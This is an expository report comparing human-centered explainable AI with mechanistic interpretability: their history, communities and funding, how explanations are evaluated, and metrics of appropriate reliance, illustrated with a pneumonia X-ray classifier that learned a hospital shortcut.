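# Human-centered explainability and interpretability for AI safety: how the two fields diverged and what each offers human oversight

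## What the two fields mean by explaining a model

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making an AI system's behavior understandable to people, by any technical means. It is needed because engineers build modern AI systems by choosing data and a training procedure, rather than by writing the rules the system follows. The procedure produces a model, which is a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. Reading those numbers does not show why a particular loan application was refused.

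Two groups of researchers work on explaining models, with different readers and mostly different tests for explanations. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, work on human-centered explainability, which starts from what users need and judges an explanation by its effect on them. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety work on interpretability, which explains a model by studying what it computes internally. One branch of this work, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the causal steps inside a model that produce its behavior. Both groups hope to help with human oversight, which is people's ability to notice when an AI system goes wrong and to correct or stop it.

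### An X-ray classifier with a shortcut

A hypothetical program estimates from a chest X-ray how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Its developers trained it on images from two hospitals. Pneumonia is common among patients at the first hospital and rare at the second, and technicians at the first place a distinctive metal tag in the corner of every image. During training, the program learns to treat the tag as a sign of pneumonia. It does very well on new images from the same two hospitals because the tag does predict the disease there. The shortcut stops working at a third hospital, which uses different tags.

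The example simplifies a real finding. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model they trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

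They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5 percent, the model scored 0.739 on its home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the home score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the model relied on it more and did worse elsewhere.

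However, Zech and colleagues saw the metal token stand out in a separate model trained to identify the hospital, not in the pneumonia classifier. Even the hospital model did not need the token. They divided each image into 49 patches, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 patches were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. A real shortcut may therefore be spread across the whole image, in traces of the scanner or file compression that people would not see, and so be harder to find than a single visible tag.

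### The radiologist's question and the auditor's

A radiologist looking at one patient's image and a program's verdict on it wants to know whether to accept that verdict. An auditor checking the model for faults before a hospital buys it wants to know what the model has learned. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed several factors that might make such needs differ. A user may want the reasons for a single decision or the general patterns in a model. A decision at the bedside leaves little time, while someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours. Users also differ in expertise. These factors fit the radiologist and the auditor fairly well, but Doshi-Velez and Kim offered them as hypotheses to test by experiment.

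Suppose both learn that the tag raises the program's score. The auditor has found a fault and can send the program back. The radiologist's position is less clear, because her patient may still have pneumonia even if the program relied on the tag. She needs help accepting the program's correct readings and rejecting its wrong ones, which HCI researchers call appropriate reliance. A warning that the program performs poorly on patients from her hospital might help her more than a precise account of the tag.

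Suppose instead that the program displays the X-ray with a cloudy patch in the left lung outlined in red, although its score came from the tag. The outline could be a good explanation for the radiologist, because it could draw her eye to a real infection that she would have missed. It would be a bad explanation for the auditor, because it would lead the auditor to approve a faulty model.

The display and the auditor's account therefore need different tests. To find out whether the display helps radiologists, a researcher has to give it to some of them, include cases that the program gets wrong, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who work without it. Testing whether the auditor's account is true does not require human participants. The researcher can remove the tag from the image, or put it into another one, and check whether the score changes as it should if the account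 is true.

### What there is to explain inside a network

The X-ray classifier is a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, makes a small adjustment, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. The first layer receives the pixels and the last gives the score. Training repeatedly changes the weights slightly until the scores for the training images are close to the correct labels. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 of these adjustable numbers, which is small by present standards.

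Activations are the numbers that the units take while the network processes one input. The weights stay the same from patient to patient; the activations change with every image. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "there is a metal tag in the corner." In the simplest case one unit stands for one feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give the example of a unit in a language model that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and that shifts the model's output toward or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. But single units often respond to several things that have nothing to do with one another. Researchers therefore often look for a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many units.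 If the activations are *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, and the pattern has the proportions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃, then the sum *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + … measures how strongly the feature is present. (In older work, and in much of XAI, "feature" simply means an input variable, such as a patient's blood pressure.)

A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that researchers describe as carrying out one behavior. In the X-ray classifier, some early units might respond to bright straight edges, later units might respond to the outline of the tag, and the connections from those later units to the last layer might push the score up. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may identify one real causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behavior.

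A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that are said to have mattered most to the output. The common method calculates, for every pixel *x*ᵢ, how much the score *S* would change if that pixel changed very slightly. This is the derivative ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, and the map colors each pixel by the size of its derivative. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such a map describes the model only for inputs close to one image, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Even a reliable map would show where the influential pixels are, but not what the network does with them.

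For an auditor, a saliency map that highlights the corner of an X-ray is a lead to test. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested such a lead. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 as recent publications had, using positive and negative images from different collections, and found that half of the predictive performance disappeared on images from elsewhere. Their saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the small markers that show which side of the body is which. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker more typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. These swaps support the claim that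 the networks relied on the markers, which the maps had only suggested.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Utility is how much the explanation improves a person's performance on a given task.

The red outline around the lung is plausible but unfaithful, though it may still be useful for some patients. Lipton discusses a system in which one model plays a game and a second model explains its strategy in words. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players gave, so its sentences could sound right without describing how the first model made its decisions. An explanation can also be faithful but useless. A printout of all seven million weights would be a perfectly faithful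 account of the X-ray classifier, but neither the radiologist nor the auditor could use it.

### Lipton's distinction: transparency and explanation after the fact

Both fields draw on two early papers written to bring order to the subject. Lipton wrote one of them when researchers often claimed that simple statistical models were interpretable and neural networks were not, usually without defining "interpretable". He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, which offers further information about a model or its decisions, often without revealing the mechanism.

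Transparency can apply to a whole model, to its parts, or to its training. A whole model is transparent if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. Its parts are transparent if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning (decomposability). Training is transparent if, for instance, one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. The X-ray classifier fails all of these tests, but some models with a reputation for transparency also fall short. A very deep decision tree, for example, is less simulatable than a compact neural network.

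Post-hoc explanations include saliency maps, sentences, and similar past cases ("the model calls this tumor malignant because it resembles these"). They are attractive because developers can keep an accurate but opaque model and explain it later. Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in this way, since how someone reaches a decision may differ from how they justify it. He also warns that if developers tune explanations until users like them, the explanations may be plausible but misleading, much as admissions officers' appeals to "leadership" have hidden discrimination.

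Lipton's distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation corresponds poorly to the divide between interpretability research and HCI. Mechanistic interpretability aims to make a model's parts transparent, but it usually applies its methods post hoc, to a finished, opaque network. Lipton said that his division was not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to uncover what a model's parameters do. HCI researchers can also test a transparent scoring rule on users as easily as a saliency map.

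### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classified the evidence for explanations, rather than the explanations themselves as Lipton did. They first asked when an explanation is needed. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need one, because its errors do little harm or its reliability is well established. An explanation is needed when the problem is not fully specified. The developers of the X-ray classifier asked for accurate scores on their data, but had no way to specify that the classifier should reach those scores for medical reasons.

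Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, which provides the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive method. For the X-ray classifier, radiologists would diagnose patients with the explanation at hand. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted its benefit compared with that of explanations written by other humans, which is a demanding baseline.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. A researcher might show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better, or show them an X-ray with an explanation and ask them to predict the program's output. In a harder version, volunteers say what would have to change in the image for the output to change. A volunteer who answered "take away the tag" would have understood the classifier, but that result would not show how radiologists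 will behave on a ward.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as sparsity (how few elements the explanation contains). Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something that matters to them.

Later authors changed the meaning of "functionally-grounded evaluation". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, uses the term for checks of faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects the model. The earlier sense used sparsity as a substitute for human understanding, but a short explanation can be false. Experiments with users can't establish faithfulness, because it is a relation between an explanation and a model. The auditor's tag swap counts as functionally-grounded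 only in the later sense.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tested faithfulness. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56 percent claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 percent included a user study. These figures are approximate because a language model produced them, and it agreed with the researchers on 88 percent of a sample of 25 answers, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

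### How authors use the two words

Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, and it still has none. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a common convention that reserves "interpretability" for models that are understandable by design and "explainability" for methods that explain opaque models afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues draw a similar line, so they place mechanistic interpretability under explainability, next to saliency maps. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "interpretability" for the ability to explain anything to a human in understandable terms, a definition that covers both fields. Barez and colleagues use it for the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. They call an analysis mechanistic when it examines the model's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening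 on those internals.

This report uses XAI for both fields together, human-centered explainability for the HCI approach within XAI, and interpretability for the study of a model's internal computation, even where a particular author prefers a different word. A transparent model, in Lipton's sense, is one simple enough to understand without such study.

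## How the two fields came to have different readers, venues and sponsors

Researchers were working on how to explain the behavior of computer programs before modern machine learning. The first programs with built-in explanations, especially of medical decisions, were the expert systems of the 1970s, which reached conclusions by following rules that people had written. Around 2000, HCI researchers faced the problem again with devices that sensed and responded to what people were doing, such as smart-home controls. They argued that users should be able to find out what such a device had sensed and how it was using that information, and they tested their designs on users. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) traced this history in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* and found that the newer machine-learning research on explanation had few links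 to the earlier work.

### A map of the literature in 2018

Abdul and colleagues presented their study at CHI, the main HCI conference. They started with 104 papers they already knew and 261 from a keyword search, then removed the irrelevant ones, leaving a core of 289. They collected 12,412 papers that cited the core and used a program to draw the whole network as a map. The program placed two core papers close together when many later papers cited both, so distance on the map reflects what later authors read together.

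The largest and most central group of papers dealt with intelligent and sensing systems, and its researchers strongly emphasized testing with real users. Another group covered interpretable machine learning and fair algorithms, and its researchers tested mostly on commonly available datasets. Abdul and colleagues described the HCI and machine-learning streams as "relatively isolated" from each other. They also found that papers on interaction design in their own field, HCI, lay far from research on the psychology of explanation.

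The map depends partly on who drew it. Abdul and colleagues were writing a research agenda for HCI and chose many of the core papers themselves. They also set the boundaries between groups by eye, although an automatic method gave largely the same groups. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a review of interpretability research, described the same map but treated two other groups as the most important: fair and interpretable machine learning, and theories of explanation. The map also predates the first public use of the term "mechanistic interpretability", so it can't show where that work would fall.

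### Miller's case for social science

Some of the strongest early criticism of XAI came from within AI research. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) thought AI researchers were designing explanations for people like themselves, as programmers often do with software. They checked a reading list that the organizers of an XAI workshop had compiled from the community's suggestions. Of the 17 research and review papers on the list that were about explanation, one had built its method on social science, and four had tested explanations with data from human experiments. They called this survey merely illustrative. They did not ask for experiments with people in every paper, and they accepted indirect tests for early-stage methods.

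Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, then set out what AI researchers could learn from more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He drew four main findings from them:

- People ask why one thing happened rather than another. A radiologist may want to know why the program gave a high score for pneumonia rather than for fluid on the lung.
- People expect one or two causes, not the complete list, and biases affect which causes they pick.
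- Citing a cause usually works better than citing a probability.
- Explaining is a social act, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes.

Miller limited his review mainly to everyday explanations of particular events, and gave less attention to scientific explanations of general relationships. His argument may therefore apply less well to the auditor's question about what the model has learned, which is closer to a scientific question than the radiologist's everyday question about one patient. An auditor may well want the complete list of causes.

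Some of the message did reach computer scientists. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) ranks the philosophical works that computer-science papers on XAI cited most. The top work is about contrastive explanation, the subject of Miller's first finding. But the top four also include *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, a 1948 article whose theory Miller and colleagues had advised the field to drop.

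### The human-centered agenda

In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) gave the HCI approach its name and central question, "explainable to whom?" An engineer and a passenger need different explanations of the same self-driving car. Ehsan and Riedl also held that an explanation does not have to show exactly how a model works, as long as it gives people useful information in an accessible form.

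In their main example, Ehsan and Riedl trained a program to play *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Sixty people played the game and explained their moves aloud, which produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations. A neural network then learned from these pairs to explain the program's moves in a human style. One version of the network used only the part of the screen that the playing program took into account, while the other used the whole screen and so could give reasons that had played no part in the move. People who watched videos of the game generally preferred the more detailed explanations, which the whole-screen version was designed to give. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that they had given up an accurate view of the program's decisions in exchange for speed. An auditor could not accept that exchange, because the program might never have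 used the reasons given.

Other HCI researchers broadened the agenda. Moshkovitz and colleagues list Q. Vera Liao and Kush Varshney's 2021 work among the calls to put people at the center of explainability research. In slides for a Royal Statistical Society talk, Liao distinguished two senses of XAI. The narrow sense covers techniques that make a model's decisions understandable. The broader sense, which practitioners use, also includes information about a system's data, functions and performance. Telling the radiologist how often the program errs at her hospital would count as XAI in the broader sense, although it involves no study of the model's internals. The slides list six of Liao's projects, all from HCI conferences or FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, rather than from general machine-learning conferences.

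Ehsan, Riedl, Liao and others also organized workshops at CHI. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of how explanations can support people who work with AI, cites two of them, one subtitled "Beyond Opening the Black-Box of AI". The 2026 edition turned to agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

### From saliency maps to circuits

Mechanistic interpretability began in image recognition. Around 2020, machine-learning researchers worked mostly on images, and for many of them interpretability meant saliency maps, whose reliability was increasingly in doubt. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's study of circuits from those maps. Starting in March 2020, the group published its work in the online journal Distill.

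According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), several members of the group moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and in 2021 turned from images to language models. They compared their work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer reconstructs readable source code from a finished program. One of their best-known results was the induction head, a mechanism that helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given the letters ABABA, it uses the B that followed an earlier A to make the model more likely to predict B next.

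Studying circuits had been a departure from earlier work in image recognition, but language-processing researchers had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016. They had studied single units and whole layers, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical information out of a network's activations. Their popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and from 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, had a conference track for this research. The newcomers therefore joined a subject that already had methods, venues and disputes, often without knowing it. One popular guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, although other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Some language-processing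 researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing their tools.

The older community had a little more contact with HCI. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), on how to define and evaluate faithfulness, cites Abdul and colleagues' map and thanks its reviewers for pointing out HCI research. But the need for that help suggests that the two literatures were far apart.

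### A movement with its own forums and funders

Many of the new researchers came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on company blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in private chat groups and at invitation-only meetings. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing, because better understanding might also help companies build dangerous systems faster.

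Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. From 2021, a training program called MATS became an important way into the field for people without a machine-learning background. Anthropic often set the field's research direction. In 2023, for example, its researchers reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and many other groups then took up the method.

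The sponsors of XAI more broadly had other concerns. Abdul and colleagues credited the field's revival largely to a program of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's call for proposals stressed evaluation with people, which Miller and colleagues welcomed. A funder who wants soldiers or analysts to use a system well has reason to ask for user studies, while one worried about what might be hidden inside a model has more reason to ask for research on its internals. None of these sources shows that funding caused the difference in tests, but funding would have reinforced that difference.

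Saphra and Wiegreffe tell this history largely from the language-processing researchers' side, although they thank Olah and other members of the newer community for discussing it with them. They credit that community with the field's new popularity, and expected some of the field's funding to disappear if opinion in AI safety turned against the research.

Since then the work has moved further into academic venues. Among the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analyzed, the share on mechanistic interpretability rose at all three leading general machine learning conferences. It rose from 8 to 17 percent at ICML and from 18 to 23 percent at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, and from 20 to 30 percent at ICLR between 2024 and 2025.

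### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As a result of this history, the word "mechanistic" has four meanings, two technical and two cultural. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal steps inside a network that explain at least part of how the network turns an input into an output. Research on the induction head counts if experiments show that the head affects the model's answer. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals is mechanistic, even one that finds only a correlation between a unit and a topic.

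The narrow cultural sense of "mechanistic interpretability" covers any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety, regardless of method. The broad cultural sense covers all AI interpretability research, especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the broad sense spread partly because students, funders and audiences wanted mechanistic interpretability, so researchers already in the field adopted the label too.

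A reader who sees the word in a title therefore can't tell whether the paper tests a causal claim. This matters to an auditor because a correlation between a unit and the metal tag on an X-ray does not establish that the unit affects the score.

### Explanations for users and explanations for developers

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) proposed dividing the whole area more simply, into explanations that help people accept or challenge a model's decisions (BLUE XAI) and explanations that help developers question the model (RED XAI). The colors come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

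| | For users (BLUE) | For model developers (RED) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible models, legal requirements, trust in predictions, ethics | Research on data, exploring models, finding and fixing faults |
| Reader | Lay users, customers, patients | Model developers, AI researchers, other technical experts |
| When they use it | Mostly while the model is in service | Mostly during training |
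| Desired qualities | Simple and easy to understand | Faithful to the model and data; useful for taking action |

Biecek and Samek wanted more XAI research aimed at developers. They thought recent surveys of the field paid too much attention to trust and lay users, and objected to reviewers who demand user studies even for tools that only developers will see.

The table describes a bank customer and a software engineer well, but it fits the radiologist less well. She uses the program while it is in service, but she is an expert, and a simple explanation that raises her trust could do harm when the program is wrong. Biecek and Samek seem to recognize this, since they say elsewhere that lay users, expert radiologists and AI developers may benefit from explanations in different ways.

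Their leading example of work for developers is also a mixed case. This 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. Its title includes a question a user might ask, "Why should I trust you?" Miller and colleagues praised the researchers for running a series of experiments to learn how people evaluate explanations, so work meant to expose a model's faults can evidently include tests on people.

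### Two fields, three, or a continuum

The developers' column also groups saliency maps with circuits, although Olah chose his term to distinguish them. Researchers form at least three groups, judging by whom they cite, where they meet and who funds them. HCI researchers study users. Many machine-learning researchers develop saliency maps and other general methods of explanation. Researchers motivated by AI safety study circuits and features, and they increasingly overlap with the older language-processing community. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) attributes the confusion over "explainable" and "interpretable" to there being several communities with a stake in the subject.

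Biecek and Samek chose two groups because two are easy to remember and apply. They knew that others had listed more, and they accepted that some work would fall in between. Their division is therefore a tool for thinking about goals and was not meant to cover all the work in the field.

The two main kinds of evidence about an explanation are tests of its utility and tests of its faithfulness. A single project can include both, so projects lie on a continuum, but the two communities differ in which kind they usually ask for.

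### How often researchers test explanations on people

Two recent counts show that researchers outside HCI rarely ask for evidence from users, but their figures differ widely. Moshkovitz and colleagues put the share of papers with user studies at 11 percent. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, put the share with human studies at 0.7 percent.

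Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model then picked out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed to do. Each published percentage is a plain average over six conference editions. The researchers checked only 25 answers, little more than one per question, which is too few to establish how accurate the answers about user studies were. The user-study rate was between 9 and 11 percent at all six editions, so random error is unlikely to explain the low figure, but the language model could have made the same mistake at every edition.

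Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research in all disciplines, and found 18,254 papers and preprints with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They narrowed these to the 253 whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found a human study in 128 of the other 237. The figure of 0.7 percent is 128 divided by 18,254.

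This calculation assumes that none of the roughly 18,000 unread papers contained a human study, though many could have. The list of second words did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched on that phrase. The figure is therefore a minimum, and possibly far below the true rate. Suh and colleagues anticipated this objection and pointed out that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at 7 percent, but they did not measure the error. They could have done so by reading a random sample of the unread papers.

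The two percentages can't be compared. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked every paper in a small, recent set from three conferences for user studies. Suh and colleagues searched a much larger set, spanning a decade and many disciplines, for certain phrases and read only the papers that matched. The difference between 11 and 0.7 percent is not evidence that machine-learning conferences do better than other venues, or that practice has improved.

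For machine-learning conferences, 11 percent is the more informative number. It is also closer to the result of an earlier review, cited by Suh and colleagues, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found evaluation with users in one paper out of five. But 11 percent is not a failure rate, because it includes papers on transparent models and internal mechanisms, some of which were never meant to help users. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that aims only at scientific understanding from their criticism. They also left out HCI conferences, where they say user studies are more common. Neither count measures how often HCI researchers check that an explanation is faithful.

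### What practitioners do with both standards

People who apply these methods often need both kinds of evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model after training. Twenty wanted to increase trust, which Biecek and Samek list under users, and 18 wanted to find faults or improve the model, which they list under developers, so at least four of the 34 had both goals. The intended readers also overlapped, with 21 respondents naming machine-learning specialists, 17 naming experts in other subjects and 10 naming non-experts.

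Twenty-four respondents used feature attribution methods, such as saliency maps, and only four used mechanistic interpretability. Respondents cited ease of use or good documentation as a reason for their choice in 18 cases, popularity in 16, and rigorous research in 10.

Survey respondents also reported how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Fifteen compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure, four ran a user study, and eight did no check. Comparison with expert knowledge, the most common method, is a weak test of faithfulness. If the X-ray classifier relies on the metal tag, a radiologist will reject a faithful explanation that points to the tag and accept an unfaithful one that outlines the lung.

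Twenty-six of the 34 still said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, about 70 percent of it came from universities, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that practitioners in earlier research were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Asked about difficulties, 15 respondents cited not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number cited trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

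## Appropriate reliance: the measure used in human-computer interaction

Appropriate reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. HCI researchers measure appropriate reliance in several ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found no agreed metric. The choice of metric matters because one can improve while another gets worse.

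### Trust, satisfaction, prediction and accuracy

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option, or who trusts the adviser in general but rejects one recommendation. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on a system accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

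Users' satisfaction with an explanation is an even weaker guide to whether they rely on the system appropriately. A radiologist could find an AI system's red outline on an X-ray clear and useful, and still accept every wrong reading the system gives.

Some researchers test whether people can predict a model's output. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) accepts this ability only as a proxy for whether trust has served its purpose. The radiologist can already see the program's output, but she needs to know whether it is right.

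The accuracy of the final decisions is the most common metric, used in 16 of the 22 experiments, but it depends heavily on how good people are without help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Their AI system is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognize perfectly when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise sort the image themselves. Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent. Their scores differ by 27 points even though they rely on the system equally well.

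*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that when the AI system is better than the person, explanations may raise accuracy merely by encouraging blind trust, without improving the person's judgment.

### Two ratios for two kinds of mistake

Schemmer and colleagues wanted to know whether advice had changed a person's mind for better or worse. That requires an answer from before the advice. In their procedure, a participant answers alone, sees the AI system's advice, and then answers again. They calculate two ratios from the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

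- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person started wrong and switched to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person started wrong and the advice was correct.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person started right and resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person started right and the advice was wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of ratios the "appropriateness of reliance". Their term "appropriate reliance" is stricter and requires that the person with advice perform better than both the person alone and the AI system alone. Their own participants did not meet this requirement, although explanations raised their RAIR.

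### An explanation that raises accuracy and overreliance

In this invented example, the radiologist and the program each decide whether 100 patients have pneumonia. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. Only the program is right in 20, and only the radiologist is right in the other 10. Working alone, she would get 70 right and the program 80. She keeps her answer whenever the program agrees with it.

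| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where both start right (60 cases) | 60 | 60 |
| Correct where only the program is right (20 cases) | 14 | 18 |
| Correct where only the radiologist starts right (10 cases) | 4 | 2 |
| Correct where both start wrong (10 cases) | 0 | 0 |
| Total correct | 78 | 80 |
| RAIR | 14/20 = 0.70 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| RSR | 4/10 = 0.40 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

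The explanation adds two correct answers overall. It leads the radiologist to accept four more pieces of good advice but also two more pieces of bad advice, so she catches only two of the program's errors instead of four. The pair does no better than the program alone. A researcher who reported only accuracy would call the explanation a success, but someone relying on the radiologist to catch the program's errors would have reason to remove it.

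Her judgment of the advice has not improved either. Without the explanation, she switches to 70 percent of the good advice and 60 percent of the bad. With it, she switches to 90 percent of the good and 80 percent of the bad. The explanation has made her switch more often, but the gap between good and bad advice is still 10 points. Switching more often helps her only because the program is right in two thirds of their disagreements. If it were right in one third, the same increase in switching would lower her score from 75 to 73.

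Real experiments have produced similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher RAIR than explanations that only marked important features, but lower RSR than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but gives no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

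The example also shows why Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which person and program agree. Under the simple definition, the radiologist follows correct advice in 74 of 80 cases even without an explanation, but in 60 of those she already had the right answer. In the 10 cases where both are wrong, though, the program's agreement may discourage her from taking a second look, and neither ratio would measure that harm. Raees and Papangelis describe a less common scheme that includes these cases by classifying all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

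### The objection from decision theory

All these counts depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the radiologist could not know when she decided. In a blog discussion of explainable AI, Jessica Hullman (2023) described a person who accepts an AI system's suggestion after correctly concluding that the system is more likely to be right than they are. If the suggestion proves wrong, most researchers would count this as overreliance. The statistician Andrew Gelman compared this to an even-odds bet that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4. A person who takes the bet and rolls a 5 loses money but has not made a mistake.

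Fok and Weld make the same objection with two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The AI system gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. On the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI system when a person should expect it to do better than they would.

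Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern, so a score of 1 on both ratios will mostly remain a theoretical goal. But their ratios do not show how far below 1 a sensible person should expect to score.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard for appropriate reliance. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI system. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the same advice and the person's own first answer. The ideal decision-maker also knows how often the person and the AI system are each right in cases that look like this one, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. The appropriate reliance level is the rate at which this ideal decision-maker would follow the AI system.

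### Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss

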